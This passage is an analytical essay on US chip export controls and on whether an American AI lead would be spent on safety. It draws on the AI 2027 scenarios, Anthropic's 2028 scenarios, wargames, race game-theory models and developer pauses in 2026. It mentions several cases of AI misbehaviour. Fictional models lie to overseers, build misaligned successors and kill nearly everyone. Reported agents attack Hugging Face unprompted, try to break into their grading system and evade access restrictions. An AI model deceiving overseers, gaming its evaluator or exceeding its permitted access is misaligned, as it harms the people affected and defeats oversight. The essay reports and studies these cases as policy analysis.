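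In the race ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and the Chinese leader, who fears both American power and misaligned AI, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development. The American president refuses because the US is winning. Agent-4 then builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and by 2030 the AIs have killed nearly everyone.

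In the slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee restricts Agent-4, then shuts it down after researchers catch it lying. Its safer replacement speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December the American lead is gone. Meanwhile, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry for national defence, to make five trailing American companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. The two countries fail to agree on a slowdown in December and reach a treaty only in July 2028, after their superintelligent AIs negotiate it. The Chinese AI is misaligned and secretly betrays its own government.

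The compute gap is the same in both endings of AI 2027 until the vote on whether to slow down, so it cannot explain why one ends in catastrophe. OpenBrain has a longer lead when it refuses the Chinese treaty than when its safety team first asks for a halt. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses up its lead in only about two months. The pause is survivable because American companies hold 70% of the world's compute and the president can concentrate most of it in one project.

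The controls help to preserve that reserve, and here the assumption about chips does determine the ending. If China had pooled 25% of the world's compute instead of 10%, and OpenBrain had still ended up with 50%, OpenBrain's advantage would have been 2 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. At the present pace of progress, the formula in the previous section gives a lead of about seven months for a ratio of 5 and about three months for a ratio of 2. Both leads would be shorter with AI doing the research, and OpenBrain might never have regained a useful one.

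The slowdown ending can be cited in favour of tighter controls, but it also required a forced merger of the American industry, a campaign of sabotage against China, and alignment research that succeeded within months. The AI Futures Project calls those technical assumptions optimistic and does not endorse many of the choices in either ending. Elsewhere it wrote that it would be happiest if the two countries stopped racing, though it told readers who care mainly about the race that nothing matters more than enforcing the chip controls. It thought enforcement could make the difference between a slight American lead that nearly disappears by 2030 and a strong one that lasts beyond 2035.

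### What the authors have changed

In notes added to AI 2027, the AI Futures Project explains that 2027 was the single most likely year when the scenario was published, and that its team's median forecasts were somewhat later. One author's median for an AI that could replace the best human programmers was 2030. An update in July 2025 made the model's median another year and a half later.

The assumption about chips is weaker if superintelligence arrives later. The AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if enforcement of the controls stayed mediocre, or by the late 2030s if it became strict. It accepted that China would be in a strong position if the rapid acceleration it forecasts, with AI doing most AI research, did not come until the 2030s. The case for using the controls to gain time is therefore strongest for people who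 expect superintelligence soon, because the compute gap may have closed by 2035.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also drops the assumption of a single American leader, giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. If OpenBrain paused for two months, both would overtake it before DeepCent did, and no restriction on exports to China would prevent that.

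Larsen, one of the five original authors, has since argued for a much slower course. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes him on a July 2026 report that recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Safety would then no longer depend on one country staying ahead, and the compute gap would matter mainly because it affects what each side could do if the agreement failed.

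### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

The two scenarios that Anthropic published in May 2026 differ in what American policymakers do now. In the first, they tighten the export controls and spend more on enforcing them, to stop smuggling, the use of foreign data centres, and the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools. They also punish distillation, help American labs share information about it, and promote American AI abroad. The November rule on remote access has since partly addressed the use of foreign data centres.

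In this scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models by 2028, and the lead is growing. Every leading lab is American. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, and the lead deters aggression and gives the United States leverage to secure China's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

In the second scenario, policymakers leave the gaps open or loosen the controls. Chinese models stay a few months behind, but China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Because American chips serve China's home market, China can export data centres full of older Chinese chips, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries. American defenders gain no security advantage from having developed the technology first.

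Anthropic does not show how it arrived at a lead of 12 to 24 months, but the formula allows a rough check. If Chinese developers get new algorithms as soon as American ones do, a 12-month lead requires a 15-fold compute gap and a 24-month lead requires a 225-fold gap. With the 11-fold gap that Anthropic expects from tighter controls, Chinese developers would have to be nearly three years behind on algorithms to trail by 24 months. Chip controls might therefore achieve a lead of about 12 months, but a 24-month lead would also require an almost complete stop to distillation and the spread of research ideas. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such a stop.

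The two scenarios pair strict policy with good results and lax policy with bad ones. Neither includes a case in which American companies use a long US lead to go faster, or one in which Beijing responds to the widening gap with theft and sabotage. In *AI 2027*, a much shorter lead is enough to provoke the theft of Agent-2 and preparations for war.

Anthropic and *AI 2027* also disagree about diplomacy. Anthropic holds that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, being behind makes China eager for a deal, but being ahead makes the United States refuse it. Both could be right about the trailing country, but they disagree about how the leader behaves, which cannot be inferred from the size of the compute gap.

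### The tabletop exercises

In wargames, players choose the moves. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Players use cards and dice and act as government leaders and company executives, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The governments are those of the United States and China, and the companies include Microsoft and Baidu.

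*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest published body of experience, drawn from people who had moderated 43 games over four years. Races destabilised the simulated world. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, which repeatedly came under strain. Cybersecurity was often critical because labs had to protect their models to keep their lead. These patterns are moderators' observations, which are weaker evidence than a count of how many games ended in a race, an act of sabotage or a deal.

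*Beyond human control* (2025) describes a game in Paris played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The link between embargo and invasion was the moderator's own judgement, but a former official could easily leave believing that the game had demonstrated it.

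The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, but the scenario does not report how often each outcome occurred. Participants have since played versions with different instructions. In one, a capable and worried American government leads an international pause. In another, the Chinese government is capable and worried, and regards both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. China still had a hard time in that version, and one participant thought it should have pushed for a deal earlier. If the players representing a government are instructed to fear AI, a deal in the game is poor evidence that the real government wants one.

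Other organisations have written sets of scenarios instead of a single forecast, which makes readers less likely to mistake one author's assumption for a prediction. RAND compares eight long-run outcomes of human-level AI by how centralised its development is and whether the result favours the United States. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, varies the speed of progress and the concentration of power to see which problems each combination creates for governments.

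| Scenario or game | Compute gap | Capability lead | What the leader does | What the trailing country does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Small if China builds fast | One to two years, if security holds | Uses the margin for safety, then offers China a deal | Builds quickly and steals secrets |
| AI Futures Project, race ending | 2 to 1 between leading projects | 2 months, then 3 | Keeps going and refuses a pause treaty | Pools its chips, steals a model, offers concessions |
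| AI Futures Project, slowdown ending | 2 to 1, then 5 to 1 | 2 months, then none, then a small lead | Stops to build a safer model, then races again | Catches up, seeks a slowdown, considers war |
| Anthropic, first scenario | About 11 to 1, from the estimate it cites | 12 to 24 months and growing | Sets the rules for AI and sells it abroad | Stays behind and has reason to cooperate |
| Anthropic, second scenario | No figure, but smaller | A few months | Feels pressure to release models quickly | Adopts AI faster and exports it cheaply |
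| *Beyond human control*, Paris game | No figure; the US team cuts off exports | No figure | Blocks all chip exports | Becomes likelier to invade Taiwan, by the moderator's ruling |

### What can be learned from them

Writing a detailed scenario exposes inconsistent claims. Someone who says that China will nearly catch up with America while having a seventh of its compute has to explain how, and *AI 2027* explains it by pooling and theft. Other people can then check each step, as they can check the 12% figure against ChinaTalk's count.

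Scenarios and games also include moves that debates about export rules tend to miss. On the estimates in the previous section, closing the rental route would widen the gap between the two countries from about 6 to about 10. In *AI 2027*, the president widens the gap between the leading projects from 2 to 5 without keeping any more chips out of China. Beijing could narrow that gap by merging its labs. An official deciding on a licence should therefore ask how many chips the largest Chinese project could gather, as well as how many the country has.

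Neither scenarios nor games can be used to estimate how likely an outcome is. If 30 of 43 games had ended in a race, the standard error on that 70% would be about 7 percentage points, and more games would shrink it. But the figure would only describe how people like these players behave under these rules. All 43 games could share a mistaken rule about how soon an embargo slows China, and playing more games under that rule would not correct it. The players are also mostly experts with an interest in AI, and none of them has to answer to voters, shareholders or a politburo for what they decide in a game.

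Changing the assumption about chips can change a scenario's plot. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, an alternative to *AI 2027*, the destruction of TSMC's factories caps both countries' compute for about five years. OpenBrain still owns the largest cluster but cannot train a model more than about ten times larger than those it has. The race continues, but the sudden acceleration that leaves OpenBrain two months to decide about Agent-4 in *AI 2027* becomes much harder to reach.

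Organisers could get better evidence by assigning the chip rules at random. Half the groups would start with a threefold compute gap and half with a tenfold gap, with the same moderators and similar players. If the American teams with the larger gap paused more often, or the Chinese teams stole more, the difference would come from the gap rather than an author's plot. The result would only show how players behave in a game, but it would test an assumption that *AI 2027* and Anthropic's paper both make, that the number of chips affects what people do with the lead.

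## Judging whether a US lead would be spent on safety

The argument that chip controls buy time for safety depends on four claims:

1. The controls lengthen the American capability lead.
2. A longer lead lets American developers slow down without Chinese developers overtaking them.
3. American developers do slow down.
4. The extra time makes advanced AI less dangerous.

All four claims have to be true for the argument to hold. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it held, would give the whole argument only a 41% chance. Chip counts help in judging the first claim. For the third, *AI 2027* had to use an invented committee vote, but several American developers paused or delayed work in 2026, so there are now real cases to examine.

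Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be in front. He saw two ways to stay ahead, speeding up or holding back the adversary. He preferred to hold the adversary back with export controls, because speeding up leaves less time to be careful. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

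### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) is the fullest current statement of the argument. He writes that two things changed his mind about the pace of AI development. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to break into the system that graded their work. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

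He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
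3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not want to halt training. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used the time for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other proposed uses for the time: more careful operations, longer testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

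Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asks policymakers to stop sales of advanced chips to China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation. He also supports limits on chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft. If governments and companies carry out these measures well, he expects them to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes this prediction in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

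Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he later estimated that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Under his rule, they could not take two extra years unless the lead grew a great deal or China slowed down too. The chip measures and the third step are meant to make up the difference, but the chip measures may undermine the third step if Beijing takes them as proof of hostility.

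In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for legislation and repeated that the United States should maintain export controls while seeking coordination with China. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. He also wants a waiting period before a developer uses a much stronger model to improve the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives this period as 60 to 90 days.

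Amodei's weakest claim is that the time gained from export controls would be enough to make AI safe. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that developers can build AI safely but never explains why he believes it. If alignment needs a decade of research, six extra months will not do much. They would help more with security, because a developer can fix known weaknesses in a few months, and better-protected model weights are harder to steal whether or not anyone solves alignment.

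### What slowing down would cost

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, tried to estimate how much safety rules would set the US back in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He started with a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he considered worth a lead of one to two years. He looked at the main safety bills of the time, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results.

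Alexander guessed that the testing would cost a developer $25 million, or at most 0.1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the figure closer to 1%. He added another 1% for rules that safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would mean that a developer able to train a model 10 times larger than China's best could instead train one about 9.8 times larger. He used Institute for Progress estimates that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage from 10 to 30 times down to about 2 times.

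If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, safety rules that narrow a tenfold compute gap to 9.8-fold would shorten the US lead by about three days, while chip sales that narrow it to twofold would shorten the lead by seven months. Even if Alexander underestimates the effect of safety rules by a factor of ten, they would still shorten the lead far less than the chip sales would. His calculation is a good answer to anyone who opposes rules like SB 53 because of China but supports selling chips to China.

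It is a much weaker answer to someone who opposes a pause. The safety rules Alexander priced would cost a developer money, while a pause takes time. A developer that stops for six weeks can lose up to six weeks of its lead, about 15 times what it would lose under those rules. Amodei's proposed waiting period falls between the two. It would stop a company from using a new model to improve the next one but leave its human researchers free to continue, so a 60-day wait would shorten its lead by less than 60 days. The loss would grow as AI did more of the research, and it would recur with every major model.

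A pause would lose less of a lead than it seems to, because a developer that delays a training run while its new chips keep arriving can start a larger run afterwards and recover part of the lost time. New chips therefore partly renew a lead based on compute. This gives chip controls an advantage over other ways of staying ahead, such as keeping secrets, which stop helping once a rival learns them.

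Chinese developers may also slow down when American ones do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They distil American models, copy methods that American developers have tested, and buy training data a few months later, when it is cheaper. The article relies on an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading American labs have 16 times the compute of the leading Chinese ones, which should produce a lead of about 13 months. (The sixfold gap from ChinaTalk's earlier count compares whole countries.) Distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months, leaving a gap close to the one evaluators measure.

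If that is right, a slower leader gives its followers less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American compute or automated research would shorten the lead without eliminating it. For example, halving the American labs' compute would cut a 16-fold gap to eightfold, which by the formula shortens the lead by about three months. Holding finished models back from the public might not shorten it at all, because Chinese labs would also wait longer to distil them. But a developer that only delays releases keeps building stronger models in private, so the delay does little to address the fear that a model will escape from the lab that made it.

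These estimates depend on thin evidence about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. ChinaTalk also reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. If the safeguards last, Chinese developers will already be getting less from frontier American models, so the American lead would be longer, but an American slowdown would do less to hold them back.

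### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The company had previously promised to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy thus reflects the argument that a lead buys time for safety, since it makes a lead a condition for stopping. But chip controls give Anthropic no lead over OpenAI and Google, which are also its competitors.

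The first large pauses came in the summer. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began to release GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, and announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

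OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered all other training and use of tools by the company's most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

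These episodes show that American developers will pause after a visible failure. They are weaker evidence that a developer would use a lead to look for problems before anything goes wrong. A company whose software has just attacked another business has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever the size of the US lead over China.

Anthropic's latest delay is better evidence. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to improve alignment and the security of the company's model weights. Mynavi News adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will delay pretraining further if its safeguards are not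 good enough in January. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can be used in research to make later models more capable.

| Step | What prompted it | Length | Most it could use of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer training pause | Attack on Hugging Face | 2 weeks | 7% |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | No incident, according to Amodei | At least 6 weeks | 20%, if it ends after six weeks |
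| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps build others | A trial of a standing rule | 14 days for each such model | 7% each time |

Some people doubt that the delay was a choice. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's plan, quotes a critic who thinks Anthropic missed its schedule and called the result restraint. The article also reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in October in its share prospectus and said the purpose was to protect its weights from theft. That supports part of Amodei's account, but protecting the weights also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, so the company can't claim all of that work as a sacrifice for safety.

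### Whether China or American rivals set the limit

The length of these pauses suggests that the gap with China was not the main limit on them. With a lead of about seven months, OpenAI could have paused for several times as long as it did in the summer without a Chinese developer catching up. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A company two months ahead of Google would lose most of that lead in a six-week delay but still be well ahead of China.

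While Anthropic was delaying its next generation of models, its American rival Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing". Freedom Bunker also reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A developer can move staff to safety and still improve its models faster if AI does more of its research.

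American developers share any lead over China, so one that slows down alone to work on safety falls behind the others. A law could solve this by giving them all time for that work. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that American companies, unlike the two governments, can all come under the same rules, and his proposed waiting period would bind every American frontier developer. Without such a law, the companies will probably use most of the months gained from the chip controls to compete with each other.

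Karpf (2026) makes a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it down. Karpf does not think the industry should police itself. His objection is a reason for the government to set the pace, which Amodei also says he wants. But a company that helps write the rules can still shape them to suit itself.

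The US government has so far shown little interest in spending a lead on safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, as arguing that "every month counts" because the United States was only six to nine months ahead. Amodei gives a similar figure, 6 to 12 months, but concludes that developers have room to slow down a little, so the size of the lead does not settle whether to slow down.

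A longer lead might not persuade people like Sacks either. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down comfortably, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks people will fear China however long the lead is, because they can always point to another Chinese strength, such as its electricity supply, engineers or factories. Supporters of the controls could answer her by saying in advance how long a lead would be enough, for example that a 12-month lead was enough for a three-month pause. Others could then hold them to it.

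The share of the US lead that developers would spend on safety matters to an official deciding on an export licence. On the earlier estimates, closing the route through rented data centres would add about two to four months to the lead. If developers spent a fifth of that on safety, which is the most generous reading of Anthropic's delay, safety work would gain 12 to 24 days. The gain could be much larger if a law made every American developer wait, and close to nothing if each developer used the extra time to try to overtake the others.

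### The case against racing for a lead

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions hold, a state that is about to lose has a strong motive to attack first, and both sides have a motive to rush. The paper concludes that a race raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and damage to liberal democracy.

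They also think the choice between racing and holding back is a trust dilemma, which people have misread as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each country would most like both to hold back and races only because it expects the other to. If, for example, holding back together is worth 4 to the United States, racing alone 3, racing together 2, and holding back alone 1, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same.

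If the United States is far enough ahead, holding back alone might be worth 1.8 instead of 1, and it would need only a one-in-six chance of Chinese restraint to justify its own. This is the best reply to Katzke and Futerman in defense of the controls, because a lead could make American restraint easier. But the same lead makes it more dangerous for China to hold back alone, so China would need more trust in the United States, and the controls have probably reduced that trust.

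*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) concludes that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is in nobody's interest. It gives three arguments. First, a race makes catastrophe more likely, including through nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to succeed. Second, the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers, so winning is worth less than it seems. Third, cooperation, perhaps along with carefully designed deterrence, offers much of the same protection at lower risk.

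Amodei could answer that he wants to hold China back so that the United States does not have to race, and that much of the danger Dung describes comes from developers rushing. This reply works for loss of control but less well for nuclear instability, because a country that fears falling behind may not care whether its rival got ahead by speeding up or by holding it back. If Dung is right that winning brings no decisive advantage, falling behind also does less harm, and the United States could slow down with a small lead or none. Amodei disagrees because he thinks a China that led in AI could dominate democracies militarily. Their disagreement over what winning brings probably matters more to their positions than anything about chips.

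Cooperation also requires a willing partner. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that only compelling evidence of danger would make two rival powers stop, and that such evidence did not yet exist. He now says the 2026 incidents make slowing down urgent, so by his own reasoning cooperation should be more plausible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

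Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, objects to governments giving up safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that a lead lasts months, but skipping oversight can cause permanent harm. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Once a developer has released a model that helps people make biological weapons, nobody can undo the release, even if the lead that justified it has disappeared.

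The 2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores bunch together when the best models have nearly mastered a test, even if one of them got there many months earlier. Measured in months, the American lead did not collapse. But Abiri's argument requires only that leads be short compared with the harm, and seven months is short. His argument is strong against Sacks, who would give up safety work to save a month, but it does not count against Amodei and Alexander, who want both chip controls and strict domestic rules.

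Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. For them, a lead is of little use if developers still build such AI a few months later.

### Signs that a lead is going to safety

An assessor should look first at what happens inside the companies, because a delayed release can hide continued progress. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, when he endorsed Amodei's essay, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. If companies are using a lead to make time for safety work, the abilities of their best internal models should rise more slowly than their chips and methods would allow. METR's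 finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace is evidence against this, although it came too early to show the effect of the delay in pretraining.

Outsiders can judge whether a US lead would be spent on safety only if they see the evidence. Thezvi reports that the companies have given evaluators some access, but not to everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. An evaluator who can read training plans and publish a disagreement with the company is a much better sign than one who only tests finished models.

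A developer serious about safety would say before a pause what it needs to fix, and would stay paused past the planned end date if it had not fixed it. If Anthropic starts pretraining on its new date in January without showing that its security and alignment have improved, the critics who called the delay a missed deadline will have a stronger case. A further delay while Google and OpenAI moved ahead would be strong evidence that Anthropic was delaying for safety.

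Transfers of staff and compute are easier to count, but the totals can be misleading. Moving 100 people to safety work is a bigger commitment for a company with 1,000 technical staff than for one with 5,000, and it means little if AI agents take over their old jobs. The share of chips a developer uses for alignment and security would be a better measure, particularly if evaluators could confirm it.

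The most direct test is whether developers pause for longer as the lead grows. Suppose the November rule on rented chips helps to widen the American lead from seven months to ten. If developers then wait ten weeks before a major training run instead of six, or Congress requires a waiting period and they comply, they are using some of the extra lead for safety. If they still wait six weeks, they have used none of the three extra months for safety, the purpose safety researchers had in mind.

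## Predicting how the trailing country behaves as the gap widens

Even if American developers used a longer lead to work on safety, the world could become more dangerous if China took bigger risks because it was further behind. Game theorists have made two opposed predictions. One is that a close race is the most dangerous, because either side could win by skipping a little more testing, and that a wide gap lets both be more careful. The other is that a country well behind has little to lose, so it deploys systems it does not understand, steals its rival's models or sabotages its rival's projects. Chip controls widen the gap, so whether they reduce or increase the danger depends on which prediction is right.

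### Why a close race makes both sides careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work extends. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's caution is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

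A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity runs from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader chooses caution s. The trailing team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e) × s to it. Or it can lower its own caution to just under s minus the gap in capability, which wins the race and is worth about s − gap. The leader can raise its caution until the trailing team is indifferent between these options:

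(1 − e) × s = s − gap, so s = gap / e

In this model, the probability of disaster is 1 − gap / e, where e is the enmity. The probability falls to zero once the gap is as large as the enmity, and a wider gap never raises it.

Because the risk depends on the ratio of gap to enmity, a control that widens the gap by 25% makes the race safer only if it raises enmity by less than 25%. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 60%. Widening the gap to 0.25 cuts the risk to 50%, but if the controls also raise enmity to 0.8, the risk rises to 69%. People who see the controls as an escalation are in effect predicting that enmity will grow faster than the gap.

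The model's gap can be roughly converted into months. A gap of 1 is the advantage a team would get by dropping all its precautions. If that would save a year, the present American lead of about seven months is a gap of 0.58, and with enmity of 0.8 the risk is 27%. If it would save ten years, the risk with the same lead is 93%, and three more months of lead would reduce it only to 90%. So the benefit of a few extra months depends heavily on how long it takes to make AI safe, which nobody knows.

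### A worked example at three gap sizes

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. The leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × difference in scores))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is very large, the higher score wins for certain, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. The leader's caution is then gap / e, and the trailing state's is (1 − e) times that.

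If two states have enmity of 0.8 and the gap between them is 0.2, the leader's caution is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and the trailing state's is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The leader wins, so the total risk is 1 − 0.25 = 75%. The table shows the same calculation for two wider gaps, followed by the equilibria when luck matters (m = 5). In that case, the total risk is the sum, over both states, of the state's chance of winning times its chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

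| Race | Gap | Leader's caution | Trailing state's caution | Trailing state's chance of winning | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No luck | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0% | 75% |
| No luck | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0% | 50% |
| No luck | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| Luck (m = 5) | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 41% | 47% |
| Luck (m = 5) | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 33% | 39% |
| Luck (m = 5) | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 22% | 12% |

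Luck makes a close race safer because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory, but it also leaves some risk when the gap is wide. At a gap of 0.8, the leader takes every precaution, and the 12% risk comes entirely from the chance that the trailing state wins with a system it has not made safe. The trailing state's caution hardly depends on the gap, so widening the gap lowers the risk by making the leader more careful and the trailing state less likely to win.

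In this example, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous. They find that both states then take less care, because each bears the consequences of the other's carelessness however careful it is. AI is probably closer to this case, because systems can cause harm before anyone wins the race. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

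### When a wider gap raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy safely. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing, and −1 for a disaster.

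A trailing state that deploys early has to use technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it had learned to handle. Catching up can therefore make it safer, which cannot happen in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Whether a gap or a tie is more dangerous depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance. Stafford and colleagues use "low-tech performance" to mean the chance that the trailing state settles the race by deploying its basic version of the technology.

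| Enmity × low-tech performance | What the trailing state does | More dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to twice the disaster risk of a careful deployment | Waits until the technology is safe | Neither, as the risk is zero |
| Above that, up to a second threshold | Waits unless it catches up | A tie |
| Above the second threshold | Deploys while still behind | A gap |

They prove this pattern for cases in which careful deployment carries little risk, deploying the most capable version carries a moderate risk, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. In their numerical example, careful deployment has a 1% risk. If low-tech performance were 14%, both states would wait for safety as long as enmity stayed below about 0.14.

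A wider gap therefore lowers the risk when the two states are only moderately hostile, or when the trailing state is too weak to win even by cutting corners. It raises the risk when they are very hostile and the trailing state is still capable enough to win that way. The public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* emphasises this second result.

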